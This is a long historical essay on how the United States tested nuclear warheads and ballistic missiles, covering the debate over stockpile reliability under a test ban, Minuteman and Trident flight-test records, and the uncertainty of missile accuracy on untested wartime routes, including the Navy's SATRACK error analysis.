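Newspapers reported the duds in December 1978, during a debate over a treaty to ban explosive tests. Rosengren took up the subject in his 1983 study, *Some Little-Publicized Difficulties with a Nuclear Freeze*, and argued from the record of several warheads that a ban would severely weaken the country's ability to keep its stockpile reliable. Opponents of a ban often cited the study.

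Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, disagreed. In *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report* he examined whether its examples supported the case for continued testing, and after Rosengren defended the study, Kidder responded again in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* (1987). The second paper divides the troubled warheads into those with problems that engineers could find and correct without explosive tests (the W56, W58 and W68) and those that had not been adequately tested before they entered the stockpile (the W45, W47 and W52). Kidder concluded that neither group showed that explosive tests were necessary to maintain weapons that had been thoroughly tested before stockpiling.

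In March 1987 five congressmen and Senator Edward Kennedy asked Livermore's director to let Kidder study the question further. The director agreed, and also commissioned the report by Miller and colleagues, whose laboratory relied heavily on testing. The two reports appeared that October and reached opposite conclusions.

Miller and colleagues counted fifteen weapon systems that had needed explosive tests after deployment, about a third of the designs introduced since 1958. The testing programme had revealed the problem in three-quarters of these cases. Experts had believed each weapon reliable and adequately tested when it entered the stockpile. "There is no such thing as a 'thoroughly tested' weapon", they wrote, since a design usually had fewer than ten explosive tests in its lifetime. Nine successes in nine tests would show with 90% confidence only that reliability was at least 77%, even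 if age, temperature and handling made no difference.

They also conceded that engineers had corrected most stockpile problems without an explosive test. They attributed this to the experience that the people making those judgements had gained from such tests.

Kidder's October report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons during a Low-Threshold or Comprehensive Test Ban*, found that the experience with 14 often-cited designs had "little if any relevance" to the weapons of 1987. Kidder judged those weapons robust enough that engineers could rebuild them without explosive proof tests, provided the government prepared, for instance by securing the supply of materials.

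### Three warheads and two readings

The W52, a warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile, fits Kidder's reading best. In 1959 two accidents at Los Alamos, the other US weapons laboratory, killed six people and showed that the conventional explosive planned for the W52 was too easily set off. The designers substituted a safer one during the moratorium, relying on calculation and non-nuclear experiments. They were so confident in the new design that they did not test it promptly when testing resumed, and the warhead entered the stockpile in April 1962. When they tested it in early 1963, it produced about 1% of the expected yield. They had a successful redesign within three months. The laboratory could have held an explosive test before deployment, and one would have been enough to reveal the fault.

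The W45, which armed a naval air-defence missile and two Army weapons, is a less clear-cut case. Its designers did part of their work during the moratorium, which fits Kidder's argument. But when they tested the warhead in an aged condition, it gave half its expected yield, a problem that a test of a new one would not have revealed. They could easily calculate how fast its materials decayed, but it was hard to predict how the decay would affect the explosion, and they needed five tests to settle the yields and a new maintenance procedure. The moratorium also cannot explain every case of this kind, because scientists had the same worry about the B28, whose tests dated from before the moratorium. A further test of the B28 supported its existing maintenance procedure.

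| Fault | How engineers found it | Would an explosive test of a new warhead have revealed it? | Explosive tests used in the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| W47: corroded fissile material | Inspection | No | One, to set a limit on corrosion |
| W47: jammed safing device | Inspection and bench tests | No | One, to certify the new primary |
| W45: loss of yield with age | Explosive test | Only with aged parts | Five |
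| W52: substituted explosive | Explosive test | Yes | One, to certify the redesign |

Kidder is right about the origin of the fault in the W47's safing device. With more tests in 1959, Livermore might have made the primary inherently safe and never needed the device. But the deployed warhead's defect was mechanical, and no explosive test of a new W47 would have exposed it. Livermore is right that the eventual remedy involved an explosive test. Its argument is weaker if it means that only such tests can reveal a dud, because engineers found these duds without one.

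A jammed mechanism did not always require an explosive test. In 1963 engineers found that the arming mechanism of another Livermore warhead, the W56 for the Minuteman missile, was also stopping short. They had built only 160 of the warheads, and they recalled them all to be rebuilt with a small design change. They judged a test explosion unnecessary. With the W47, by contrast, a first repair had already failed and the problem was getting worse. Under a permanent test ban, Livermore might have had to replace the W47's devices every few years or accept a known proportion of duds.

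Kidder's phrase "thoroughly tested" is useful only if engineers can tell which weapons deserve it before a fault appears. Around 1980 they had good reason to think that the W80, a cruise-missile warhead, was ready. It had passed explosive tests, and non-nuclear tests at the lowest temperature it was meant to withstand. Then, in a final explosive test at that temperature, the primary produced only a small fraction of its expected yield. Kidder could fairly answer that the test caught the fault before deployment. But the surprise prompted a similar test of the B61, a bomb that had been in the stockpile in one version or another since 1968. Nobody had thought the B61 insufficiently tested until the W80 failed, yet it had a milder form of the same weakness and needed a design change.

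Livermore forecast that designers' judgement would decay once explosive tests stopped, perhaps within three to five years. In 1997, five years after the last US explosive test, senators were considering a permanent ban, and *Senate Hearing 105-267* put the 1987 report back on the record.

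## Minuteman flight tests and the missiles left in their silos

The Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM, went on alert in October 1962, and by April 1967 the Air Force had a thousand of them in silos from Montana to Missouri. Almost everything the Air Force knew about how they would fly came from launches in California with dummy warheads.

For an operational test, the Air Force picks a missile at random from a deployed field so that the unit can't offer its best one. The regular crew runs a countdown with the missile still in its own silo and stops just short of launch. Workers then take the missile to Vandenberg and put it in a similar silo. They replace its nuclear re-entry vehicles with instrumented ones of the same weight and balance. The same crew completes the countdown and fires the missile towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands about 6,800 km away, where radars track the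 descent.

Wilkes and colleagues questioned whether such tests are operationally realistic because of the four-month wait before firing. The wait can be longer. OConnor and Truesdell (2021) reported in *Faces of GT-239* that preparations for an August 2021 launch had begun ten months earlier. Random selection stops a unit from specially preparing a missile before it is selected, but cannot prevent extra care afterwards.

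Operational tests are only part of a missile's trials. Wilkes and colleagues describe six kinds, each realistic in some respects and artificial in others.

| Kind of test | What it reproduces | What is artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | A new part in real flight | The rest of the missile is an old booster |
| Development test, typically 20 to 30 flights | The whole missile, as a series of prototypes | Engineers and contractors launch it, at first from an open pad in ideal weather |
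| Initial operational test | An early production missile, fired by a military crew from a silo or a submerged submarine | The launch takes place on a test range |
| Demonstration and shakedown test | For the Navy, a new or overhauled submarine and its crew | Only three tubes hold real missiles, and the crew fires one of them |
| Follow-on test | A missile that has spent time in service | An ICBM has left its silo months before |
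| Ageing test | The condition of old stages and parts | Much of the work takes place on the ground |

### Why the Joint Chiefs needed 30 to 40 flights

The Joint Chiefs' standard for initial operational tests, a ten-point margin at 90% confidence, translates into a minimum number of flights. If a proportion p of n flights succeeds, the standard error of that result is √(p(1 − p)/n). In a bell-shaped distribution, 90% of results fall below a point 1.28 standard errors above the centre. The standard therefore requires

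1.28 × √(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ 0.10

which means that n must be at least 164 × p(1 − p). A missile that succeeds half the time needs 41 flights, one that succeeds 70% of the time needs 35, and one that succeeds 80% of the time needs 27. Planners do not know p in advance, but 41 flights are enough whatever it turns out to be.

At a success rate of 90% the formula gives only 15 flights, which is too few because the bell-shaped approximation works badly when failures are rare. For a missile that never fails, a single flight would satisfy the formula, whereas the exact zero-failure bound requires 22. An exact calculation for 27 successes in 30 flights gives a lower bound of 79%, which is eleven points below the success rate and narrowly misses the standard. With 36 successes in 40 the bound is 81%, nine points below, which meets the standard. A series of 30 to 40 flights is therefore about right for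 the sort of missile the Air Force hoped to have. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a RAND report for the Air Force, put system reliability at about 87% for the Minuteman II and 85% for the Minuteman III.

Every flight from Vandenberg uses that base's own silo, cables and launch equipment, so even many flights cannot test a silo in North Dakota beyond the point where its countdown is stopped. The Air Force could reproduce some of the missing conditions at Vandenberg. In 1967 and 1968 it fired Minuteman Is there in "Cold/Heat Soak" tests to learn how prolonged exposure to extreme weather affected them. But it had to know which conditions to reproduce, and it could not move the North Dakota silo to California.

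The Minuteman II was on alert for more than three years before its first operational test. According to Strategic Air Command's *SAC Missile Chronology 1939-1988*, the first of these missiles went on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in January 1966. The command launched 17 Minuteman IIs from Vandenberg over the next three years, some of them to try out launching by radio from an aircraft or sending up a communications package. The operational tests, which were meant to establish the missile's reliability, did not begin until 16 April 1969, and the first one failed.

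### Seven seconds of fuel

The Air Force did try to launch from operational silos. On 27 November 1964, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara approved Project Long Life, a plan to fire three modified Minuteman Is from Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. Each would carry enough first-stage propellant for seven seconds of flight, and its upper stages and re-entry vehicle would be inert. A crew launched the first on 1 March 1965 from a silo near Newell. Kirtland Air Force Base's *First Minuteman I launch* gives the missile's range as about two miles.

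The launch showed that a regular crew could get a Minuteman out of an ordinary silo. It tested the command link, first-stage ignition and the missile's escape from its own exhaust. It could not test stage separation, and the seven-second flight provided little evidence about guidance. The other two launches planned at Ellsworth never took place, and the next attempts used the newer Minuteman II at Grand Forks.

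*Project Long Life II* (2012), from the Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site, describes what happened there. The Air Force planned a launch for 12 October 1966 but postponed it after finding a fault in the missile's special test equipment. On 19 October about 150 people gathered on the prairie, including generals, reporters and five farm families whom the Air Force had moved out of their homes. Then an electronic part meant to isolate the test missile from the armed missiles around it failed. A helicopter went to fetch a replacement, but the commanders decided that a hurried repair was too risky and called off the launch. The Air Force said that it could have gone ahead in a war.

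The spectators returned on 28 October. This time two launch crews turned their keys together, but the first stage failed to ignite and the missile stayed in its silo. A third attempt, under the new name Giant Boost, also failed. The historic site dates it to the summer of 1967, but Strategic Air Command, which ran the operation, dates it to 14 August 1968. The Air Force then rushed a seven-second missile to Vandenberg and launched it successfully. According to the historic site, the Air Force has never again launched an ICBM from an operational silo.

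If each Minuteman II launch had had the 87% chance of success that Builder and colleagues later reported, three failures in a row would have had a probability of about one in 450. Leaving out the 19 October failure, which involved a part that would not have mattered in war, raises the probability to about one in 60. Both calculations assume the failures were independent, but a flaw in the modifications could have made every attempt fail without affecting an ordinary missile.

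The successful launch from Vandenberg slightly weakens that excuse. A modified seven-second missile worked in California after modified missiles had failed in North Dakota, as one would expect if something was wrong with the Grand Forks silos or their equipment. But the same thing could have happened if the modifications worked only some of the time, and one success is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

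A modified missile can fly only if its original parts and its added parts all work, so the Ellsworth success was real evidence that the original parts worked. A failure could come from either set of parts, so engineers can learn little about the originals from it until they find the faulty part.

### Forty per cent out of action

In February 1967 Harold Brown, then secretary of the Air Force, assured Senator Milton Young of North Dakota that the failed launches did "not reduce our confidence in Minuteman II reliability". A month earlier, at a meeting in the Air Force secretary's conference room, Brigadier General Arthur Cruikshank, who was in charge of the Minuteman programme, had said that about 40% of the new missiles were out of action. Questioning revealed that their guidance systems had failed. Ernest Fitzgerald, a senior Air Force official who took part, described the meeting in a memoir,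 *The High Priests of Waste*, which The New York Review of Books quoted in 1980.

Fitzgerald's figure is one man's recollection, but the known life of the guidance sets makes it believable. *Minuteman II Missile*, a page on a private history site, says that the new sets, which used novel microcircuits, ran for an average of only hundreds of hours between failures, compared with about 5,000 for those in the Minuteman I. If the new average was 500 hours, a wing of 150 working missiles would have lost about seven sets a day. If each failed missile then waited about two weeks for a working set, about 40% of the missiles would have been out of action at any one time. The manufacturer, Autonetics, was struggling to supply sets for new missiles while replacing failed ones. It eventually corrected the fault, and the guidance system went on to have a good record.

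Brown and Cruikshank could both have been right. Reliability normally refers to missiles that are ready for launch, and everyone knew that these were not. War planners need to know both how many missiles are ready and how reliable those missiles are. If 60% of missiles are ready and 87% of those work, only 52% of the force would work.

Flight tests were very unlikely to reveal the guidance failures. A guidance set runs for months in the silo, but the Minuteman II's three stages burn for less than three minutes in all. A set with an average life of 500 hours has about one chance in ten thousand of failing in that time, assuming the strain of flight does not add to the risk. The Air Force learned of the failures because the sets run continuously on alert, so a broken one is noticed at once, unlike the jammed safing device in the W47.

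Twenty years later the MX had similar trouble. In 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Defends MX as Best Missile System in World*, eight of the 22 deployed missiles were waiting for working guidance systems. Two of the five most recent test shots had also landed outside the target zone, and the Air Force postponed further firings until the next year while it looked for the cause.

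### Giant Patriot and the simulated launches

The seven-second launches needed no elaborate safety system because the missile could not go far. Controllers would need a way to destroy a missile that strayed during a full-range flight from an operational silo. Strategic Air Command successfully tested an internal destruct system on a Minuteman II at Vandenberg on 13 June 1972, in a flight nicknamed Giant Patriot. Defense officials then proposed to fire unarmed Minuteman IIs from silos in Montana, over the states to the west and into the Pacific, but Congress refused to pay for the flights in 1974.

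Giant Patriot would have filled the largest gap in the flight programme. A single trial would have tested an operational silo, all three stages and the guidance system, although the missile would still have flown west instead of north towards the Soviet Union. It would also have crossed inhabited country and dropped its first stage there. For an earlier flight of seven seconds, the Air Force had judged it enough to move five farm families.

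On 17 August 1970 Strategic Air Command returned to Grand Forks to begin a safer series, the Modified Operational Missile tests, which exercised every launch procedure except engine ignition. It held five, the last at Minot, North Dakota, in May 1973, and then replaced them with a programme called Simulated Electronic Launch-Minuteman. In the first of the new exercises, completed at Ellsworth on 1 February 1974, eleven Minuteman IIs received launch commands from test control centres and an airborne command post, and all eleven simulated launches succeeded.

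These simulations have some advantages over a flight from Vandenberg. The missiles stay in their own silos, so a February exercise can test them in a Dakota winter, and none of them is used up. A simulation can also involve many missiles at once, whereas the simultaneous launches that Strategic Air Command lists at Vandenberg involved two missiles each. Eleven successes out of eleven in a single exercise give a lower bound of 81% on the success rate, at 90% confidence.

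That bound covers only the steps before ignition. On 28 October 1966 the crews at Grand Forks followed their procedures, but the motor did not light. A simulated launch of the same missile might well have counted as a success, depending on where in the firing circuit the fault lay. The simulation also leaves out the missile's exit from the silo and everything after it. Technicians also have to configure the missiles for it beforehand.

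The Air Force therefore combines two partial tests. Simulations cover the silo up to ignition, and flights from Vandenberg cover ignition and what follows. This assumes that a motor that lights in a California test silo would also have lit in the silo where it stood for years. That is probably true of most missiles, since the silos are built to the same design, but the only direct evidence is one success at Ellsworth in 1965 and the failures at Grand Forks.

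### Fewer flights of an older missile

The flights have become much rarer. Strategic Air Command fired 44 Minutemen of all types from Vandenberg in 1970 and 14 in 1976. By 2021 its successor, Air Force Global Strike Command, was scheduling three or four Minuteman III flights a year, as OConnor and Truesdell reported. At that rate, 30 flights take seven and a half to ten years.

Most recent flights have succeeded, including one on 5 November 2025, but on 1 November 2023 controllers had to destroy a Minuteman III over the Pacific after something went wrong in flight. The officers who run the tests do not present them as complete. After a launch by a team from Minot, Colonel Craig Ramsey, the test squadron's commander, said that the flights demonstrated "one part of the operational capability" of the system (*Minuteman III Launched from Vandy*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

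Sentinel, the replacement for the Minuteman III, is years behind schedule. In July 2024 the Defense Department decided to continue with it although its estimated cost had risen by 81%, to about $141 billion. The Air Force had planned to reuse the Minuteman silos but has since concluded that it will need mostly new ones. Early in 2026 it was aiming for a first launch in 2027, from a pad. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2025 that the Minuteman III might have to serve until 2050. Three or four test flights a year until then would use up 75 to 100 more missiles, which nobody makes any longer.

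### Two British failures

Britain's submarines carry American-built Trident missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy. The Royal Navy fires one only every few years, usually as a demonstration and shakedown test after a submarine's refit. In June 2016 HMS Vengeance launched a missile off Florida that veered off course. The government did not disclose the failure, and the public learned of it from the Sunday Times in January 2017, six months after Parliament had voted to replace the submarines. The Ministry of Defence answered that the submarine and its crew had been successfully tested and certified. That is the main purpose of a shakedown test, but because Britain fires so few missiles, each firing also provides valuable evidence about the missile.

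The next British test took place on 30 January 2024, with the defence secretary, Grant Shapps, aboard HMS Vanguard. According to press reports, the missile left its tube but its first stage did not ignite, and it fell into the sea close to the submarine. Shapps told Parliament that the anomaly was "event specific" and had no implications for the reliability of the wider Trident system. The ministry declined to give details, citing national security.

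Shapps may well have been right. Test missiles carry tracking and destruct equipment that missiles on patrol do not, and a part needed only for the test stopped the launch at Grand Forks on 19 October 1966. But the US Air Force explained at the time what the part did and why its failure would not have mattered in war. The British government has given no comparable explanation of the 2024 failure, so outsiders cannot judge whether it should count against the missile.

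Attributing even one failure to the test equipment can change the success rate considerably. If a missile succeeds in eight flights out of ten, its rate is 80%, but if officials exclude one of the two failures as a fault of the equipment, the rate becomes 89%. They have a strong reason to look for such an explanation after a failure but not after a success, so even honest investigators could overestimate the rate. One safeguard would be to write down before a launch which faults will count as failures of the test alone, and to let someone outside the programme apply the rule.

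Britain's last successful firing was in 2012, and both of its launches since then have failed. The US Navy counts more than 190 successful flights of the same type of missile, so adding two failures barely changes the overall record. Combining the British and American results is reasonable if the faults arose in the missile, which both navies use. If they arose in the British submarines or in how their crews prepared the launches, the American successes are much less reassuring.

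## Accuracy on routes never flown

A missile can work as designed and still miss its target. The United States has demonstrated the accuracy of its ICBMs mainly on flights west from Vandenberg to Kwajalein, but in a war with the Soviet Union they would have flown north over the Arctic. The Air Force still tests over the Pacific. On 3 March 2026 a Minuteman III from Vandenberg sent two re-entry vehicles to Kwajalein, according to Air University's *GT 255 ICBM test launch verifies multiple reentry vehicles system reliability* (2026).

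Accuracy matters most in an attack on missile silos. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) estimated that a half-megaton warhead would destroy a Minuteman silo if it landed within about 300 m. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American officials feared that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy most of the country's ICBMs. Whether they were right depended partly on how closely the missiles' accuracy on wartime routes would match their accuracy on test ranges.

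### Inertial guidance

A guidance system can steer an ICBM only during the first several minutes of flight, while the main stages and then the bus are firing. After that, each re-entry vehicle falls freely, so it hits its target only if the bus releases it at the right place with the right speed and direction.

A land-based missile normally navigates without outside signals, using only its gyroscopes and accelerometers. Starting from the silo's known position, a computer adds up the measured accelerations to get the missile's velocity, then adds up the velocities over time to get its position.

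Accelerometers cannot sense gravity. In Bunn and Tsipis's example, an accelerometer in a falling lift would read zero although the lift was speeding up towards the ground. Engineers therefore load a mathematical model of the Earth's gravity into the guidance computer before launch. If the model is slightly wrong somewhere along the route, the missile drifts off course without its instruments detecting the drift.

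A small error in speed at release can cause a large miss at the target. On the most fuel-efficient path of 10,000 km, an error of one centimetre per second moves the impact by about 60 m, ignoring the atmosphere. On the 6,800 km route to Kwajalein, the same error moves it by about 35 m. An unmodelled pull along the flight path of five millionths of normal gravity would cause this speed error if it acted for 200 seconds.

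Bunn and Tsipis listed the main sources of error and their rough sizes at the time.

| Source of error | Typical contribution in 1983 | Why it could differ in war |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscopes and accelerometers | 100 m or more in some ICBMs | A longer route, with different accelerations |
| Re-entry | 100 m or more in some ICBMs | Different winds, air density, rain or snow |
| Gravity model | Tens of metres | Different irregularities under the route |
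| Target position | Tens of metres | Surveyors cannot visit an enemy silo |
| Fuzing | Tens of metres | A different speed and angle of re-entry |

Firing north instead of west also changes the effect of the Earth's rotation, but programmers can calculate that very precisely, so it adds almost no uncertainty. The weather at the target and small irregularities in gravity are much harder to allow for, and early estimates of accuracy sometimes ignored them. *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System*, a 1960 report, calculated how far guidance errors would throw the first American ICBM off target, but left out re-entry winds, variations in air density and "geophysical uncertainties".

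### Scatter and bias

If a crew could fire many missiles at one target, the impacts would form a scattered pattern. Bunn and Tsipis measure the CEP from the centre of that pattern, so it describes only the scatter. The bias is the distance from that centre to the target. Missiles with a CEP of 100 m and a bias of 500 m would land close together, and nearly all would miss the target.

The effect of scatter on a large attack is easier to predict than the effect of bias. If 2,000 warheads have errors that vary independently, the attacker can predict quite well how many will land close enough, just as a gambler can predict the average of 2,000 rolls of a die. But all the missiles from one silo field fly through nearly the same gravity, and all the warheads falling on another field meet similar winds. Errors from these causes are largely shared, so they average out much less across the attack.

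Once engineers have seen a bias, they can adjust the instruments or the aim point until the test shots centre on the target, but they have to predict the bias on a route that nobody has flown.

### Doubts about the Arctic route

On 4 March 1974, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee in secret session that flights from the western test range were "not really very helpful" in working out how accurate the missiles would be in war. He said this was something "we can never know". He concluded that neither side could launch a first strike with high confidence of success, and said he wanted both the president and the Soviet leaders to know it. The government later declassified his testimony.

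Schlesinger had a political reason to stress the uncertainty. He was asking Congress to pay for more accurate missiles, and some senators feared that such missiles would make a first strike more tempting. But he also had access to the test results, and it was unusual for a defense secretary to volunteer that his missiles might underperform. He warned that the American ability to destroy Soviet silos "goes to the dogs very quickly" if accuracy in war was even slightly worse than in tests.

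Andrew and Alexander Cockburn quoted the testimony in an article on missile accuracy that The New York Review of Books published in November 1980. Their main technical witness was Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised presidents on science. He explained that engineers adjusted the gyroscopes and accelerometers until the test shots landed where they should. But he said the bias changed whenever they fired a new model over the same range, or the same model over a slightly different one, and that nobody had ever calculated it beforehand. In a war, both sides would fire north for the first time. The Cockburns added that "the first shot is presumptively the only shot", which would leave no chance to correct the bias.

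Some of the article's details are weaker than Garwin's argument. An unexpected pull of gravity would send a missile astray because the accelerometers would not register the pull, so the guidance system would not correct for it. The Cockburns wrote, incorrectly, that the system would mistake the pull for a movement of the missile and steer the wrong way to correct it.

They also cited a calculation that a jet stream of 180 knots could push a re-entry vehicle 1,065 feet (325 m) off target. The calculation assumed a drag coefficient of 0.4, which is high for a slender, pointed cone. A modern re-entry vehicle would probably drift much less, but its designers would still have to allow for the wind.

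The article opened by quoting a former member of the Carter administration, identified in a footnote as Leslie Gelb, who said that the administration's "greatest single mistake" in defence policy had been to concede that such accuracy was possible. Gelb denied having said this. In an exchange of letters, Gelb, Cockburn and Cockburn (1981), he wrote that he had talked about the whole series of difficult assumptions that Soviet leaders would have to make before a first strike, and that accuracy was a very small part of one of them. The brothers replied that they had been interviewing him mainly about accuracy and had assumed that his remark referred to it. Garwin's argument did not depend on the quotation.

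### The Air Force's answer

When someone put Garwin's argument to the Pentagon, Colonel Alan MacLaren replied that gravity and the atmosphere were "unimportant if we have done our homework right" and that the Air Force understood them well enough to destroy silos. But Albert Vosburgh, who had recently held a senior post in strategic systems in the Air Force secretary's office, said people should take Garwin's arguments seriously.

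Irregularities in the Earth's gravity disturb the orbits of satellites, and by 1980 the United States had tracked many satellites over both the equator and the poles. Wilkes and colleagues thought these data were probably enough to show whether a polar route had any peculiar effect on a missile.

Satellites are less useful for measuring small irregularities in gravity, because the pull of a feature a few tens of kilometres across fades quickly with height. A missile passes close to such features just after launch, when an error has the most time to grow. But it is then still over its own country, where surveyors can measure gravity on the ground. The Air Force could compare gravity in North Dakota and California without launching anything.

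The Air Force could also test direction separately. In the 1970s, according to Wilkes and colleagues, the United States secretly fired missiles towards Oeno, a British-administered island near Pitcairn in the South Pacific, to check that they were as accurate on a north-south route as on the usual one. The tests showed no bias linked to direction. The evidence is testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

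If the missiles came from Vandenberg, as seems likely, they flew about 6,600 km, almost the same distance as from Vandenberg to Kwajalein. The comparison is therefore useful for judging the effect of direction, but it does not show how accurate the missiles would be on longer routes. The missiles also flew south over tropical ocean, so the flights did not test the effects of gravity or weather along the Arctic route.

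A bias is also harder to detect with fewer shots. For a missile with a CEP of 200 m, the scatter in each direction has a standard deviation of about 170 m. With three shots, the average impact point is uncertain by about 100 m in each direction, so a bias of that size could easily go unnoticed. Engineers would need about a dozen shots to reduce the uncertainty to 50 m. Wilkes and colleagues do not give the number of shots.

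There was also some evidence about distance. In September 1980 a Minuteman III flew 10,100 km from Vandenberg, past Kwajalein and into the ocean near Guam, the longest flight the type had made. One flight could reveal a large error, but not a bias of 100 m.

Planners raised the issue again for the MX, because its greater accuracy made small sources of error worth looking for. They worried that results from westward flights might not hold on a polar route, which was one reason they looked for new target areas. The Air Force later said that it did not need to test the MX in different directions. Wilkes and colleagues inferred that the earlier concern had never been real, but it may equally have been real until the satellite data and the Oeno results resolved it.

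### How much a bias would matter

Bunn and Tsipis took the point of view of a Soviet planner. They assumed that each warhead had a yield of 550 kilotons and a CEP of about 250 m, typical of the best Soviet missiles at the time, and that three missiles in four would work. They calculated that aiming two such warheads at each Minuteman silo would destroy 72% of the silos, and then varied the bias.

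| Bias | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| 93 m | 70% |
| 185 m | 62% |
| 278 m | 50% |

A bias of less than about 100 m would therefore hardly have mattered, because most warheads would still have landed close enough. Bunn and Tsipis thought that tests and analysis could remove the most important biases in the guidance system itself. But because many missiles would share the same gravity and weather errors, they concluded that an attacker could not rule out a bias well above 100 m.

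The CEP was uncertain too. The Soviet Union tested most of its missiles over about 6,500 km, although many wartime routes would have been nearly 10,000 km long. The United States tested its missiles into Kwajalein lagoon, which has some of the calmest air in the world. Bunn and Tsipis judged that the CEP in a real attack could easily be 10% worse than in tests. That alone would cut the share of silos destroyed from 72% to 66%.

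They estimated that an attack would destroy between 50% and 90% of the American ICBMs, allowing for uncertainty about accuracy, reliability, explosive power and the strength of the silos. They called the habit of quoting a single precise figure "grotesquely misleading".

By the same calculation, if the Soviet Union halved the CEP, two warheads per silo would destroy more than 80% of the force, even if the other factors were unfavorable. The dispute would then matter less, because an error of 10% or 20% in the estimated accuracy would make little difference to a missile twice as accurate as it needed to be. Nobody could measure accuracy on the wartime route, but a large enough margin could make an exact measurement unnecessary, so Schlesinger's "never" was too strong as a guide to what missiles could do.

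### What counted as a realistic test

MacKenzie found that people inside the missile programmes also disagreed about what the tests proved. A test is evidence about war only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and somebody has to judge which ways those are. In *Inventing Accuracy*, he asks whether there is "a sphere of the technical that is genuinely insulated from politics" (quoted in Loukissas 2006, *Reading Response*). He concludes that there was no such sphere in missile guidance.

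The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern he called the certainty trough. The engineers who produced the missile accuracy figures were fairly uncertain about them because they knew how many judgements had gone into them. People who were committed to the missiles but only used the figures had the fewest doubts. The strongest doubts came from opponents of the programme and from supporters of rival weapons such as bombers.

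Accuracy was partly a matter of fact, since a missile that lands two kilometres from its target at Kwajalein has missed, whoever is judging. The disagreement was over what tests at Kwajalein showed about accuracy on a flight to Siberia. Organisations answered in ways that suited them, as bomber generals had a reason to doubt the missiles and missile officers had a reason to trust them. The Navy found a way to address part of the disagreement by calculation.

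### Two missiles with the same score

The Navy had more reason than the Air Force to worry about unfamiliar routes, because a submarine can fire from almost anywhere in the ocean and its missiles have no single wartime route. To test the Trident missile in various directions, the Navy planned target areas at several places in the Pacific, including one near Oeno. But it could never test more than a tiny fraction of the possible routes.

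For Polaris and its successor Poseidon, the Navy had relied mainly on recording where the test warheads fell, a method engineers call "shoot and score". This was not enough for Trident, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that missile A has two independent sources of error, each of which typically contributes 60 m to the miss on the test range. Missile B has one of 80 m and one of 29 m. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

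A: √(60² + 60²) ≈ 85 m

B: √(80² + 29²) ≈ 85 m

The missiles do equally well on the range. Now suppose that the second error is three times as large on the wartime route:

A: √(60² + 180²) ≈ 190 m

B: √(80² + 87²) ≈ 118 m

Missile A has become much less accurate than missile B. More test shots would not have revealed this, because even a thousand impacts on the range would have shown an accuracy of 85 m for both.

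A bias can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose the first error makes a missile land 20 m too far on average, and the second makes it land 20 m short. The errors cancel out on the test range, so the engineers see no bias. On a route where the second error triples, the missile lands 40 m short on average. Garwin had described this kind of bias, which changes with the route. To predict it, engineers had to know the size of each error separately.

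### Tracking the whole flight

The Navy developed SATRACK, short for satellite missile tracking, to do this. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which evaluated the Navy's missiles, proposed it in May 1973 after finding that radar would not be precise enough. At first they wanted the Navy to launch six satellites of its own. In September 1974 the Defense Department told the Navy to use the planned Global Positioning System (GPS) instead, which made SATRACK the first system committed to using GPS.

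In *The SATRACK System*, Thompson, Levy and Westerfield describe how the system works. Antennas on the test missile pick up signals from all the GPS satellites in view. A translator shifts the signals to another frequency and relays them to a ship or ground station, which records them. After the flight, engineers at the laboratory replay the recording and follow the phase of the radio waves to measure changes in the distance from the missile to each satellite to within a few millimetres.

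The missile also transmits the position and velocity that its own guidance system has calculated. The difference between these and the satellite measurements is the guidance error at that moment. Each flight gives the engineers a long series of these errors, whereas shoot and score gives them only the point of impact.

The series lets them separate errors that are combined in the final miss. Suppose one error grows in proportion to time and another grows with the square of time. Halfway through the powered flight, the first has reached half its final size and the second only a quarter. If the total is 45 m at the halfway point and 120 m at the end, the two errors must be 60 m each at the end. If it is 50 m at the halfway point and 120 m at the end, they must be 80 m and 40 m. The errors are added directly here because they occur in a single flight, while the earlier calculation combined their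 typical sizes over many flights.

The engineers also had to verify SATRACK's own accuracy. They fed simulated flights with known errors through the whole system and checked whether it recovered those errors. In October 1977 the laboratory launched Transat, a modified navigation satellite that carried missile translators and behaved like a Trident coasting through space. The engineers could track Transat independently and compare the results with SATRACK's. Tests with Transat and with equipment at a surveyed point on the ground showed that errors in the published GPS orbits were about three times as large as expected. The engineers adopted better orbit software in January 1982 and reprocessed about 20 earlier flights.

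Analysts knew the velocity at release to within about 2.7 cm per second for the first 31 operational and shakedown flights of the Trident I missile that they analysed. By 1998, they knew Trident II's velocity to better than 3 mm per second throughout the flight. On a 10,000 km route, an error of 3 mm per second corresponds to about 18 m at the target.

### The error model

Real missiles have many sources of error, so engineers write the problem with matrices. Payne and Feltquate, in *Incorporation of Non-Destructive Centrifuge Tests into Missile Guidance Assessment*, set out the method at a conference in December 1996. For a single flight, in slightly simplified notation, the equation is

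z = He + v

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | The list of measured guidance errors at successive moments of the flight |
| e | The unknown underlying errors: those in the starting position, velocity and orientation, and those in the gyroscopes, accelerometers and clock |
| H | The sensitivity matrix, which gives the effect of one unit of each underlying error on each measurement |
| v | Random noise in the satellite measurements |

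The engineers calculate H from the laws of motion. They start from an equation for how errors develop during flight,

dx/dt = Fx + Gy

Here x contains nine errors in position, velocity and orientation, and y contains the instrument errors. F and G depend on the missile's thrust and position, so they differ from one route to another. The engineers treat y as constant during a flight, because Trident II's instruments are very stable and the motors burn for only a few minutes.

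With enough measurements, the best estimate of the underlying errors is

ê = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z

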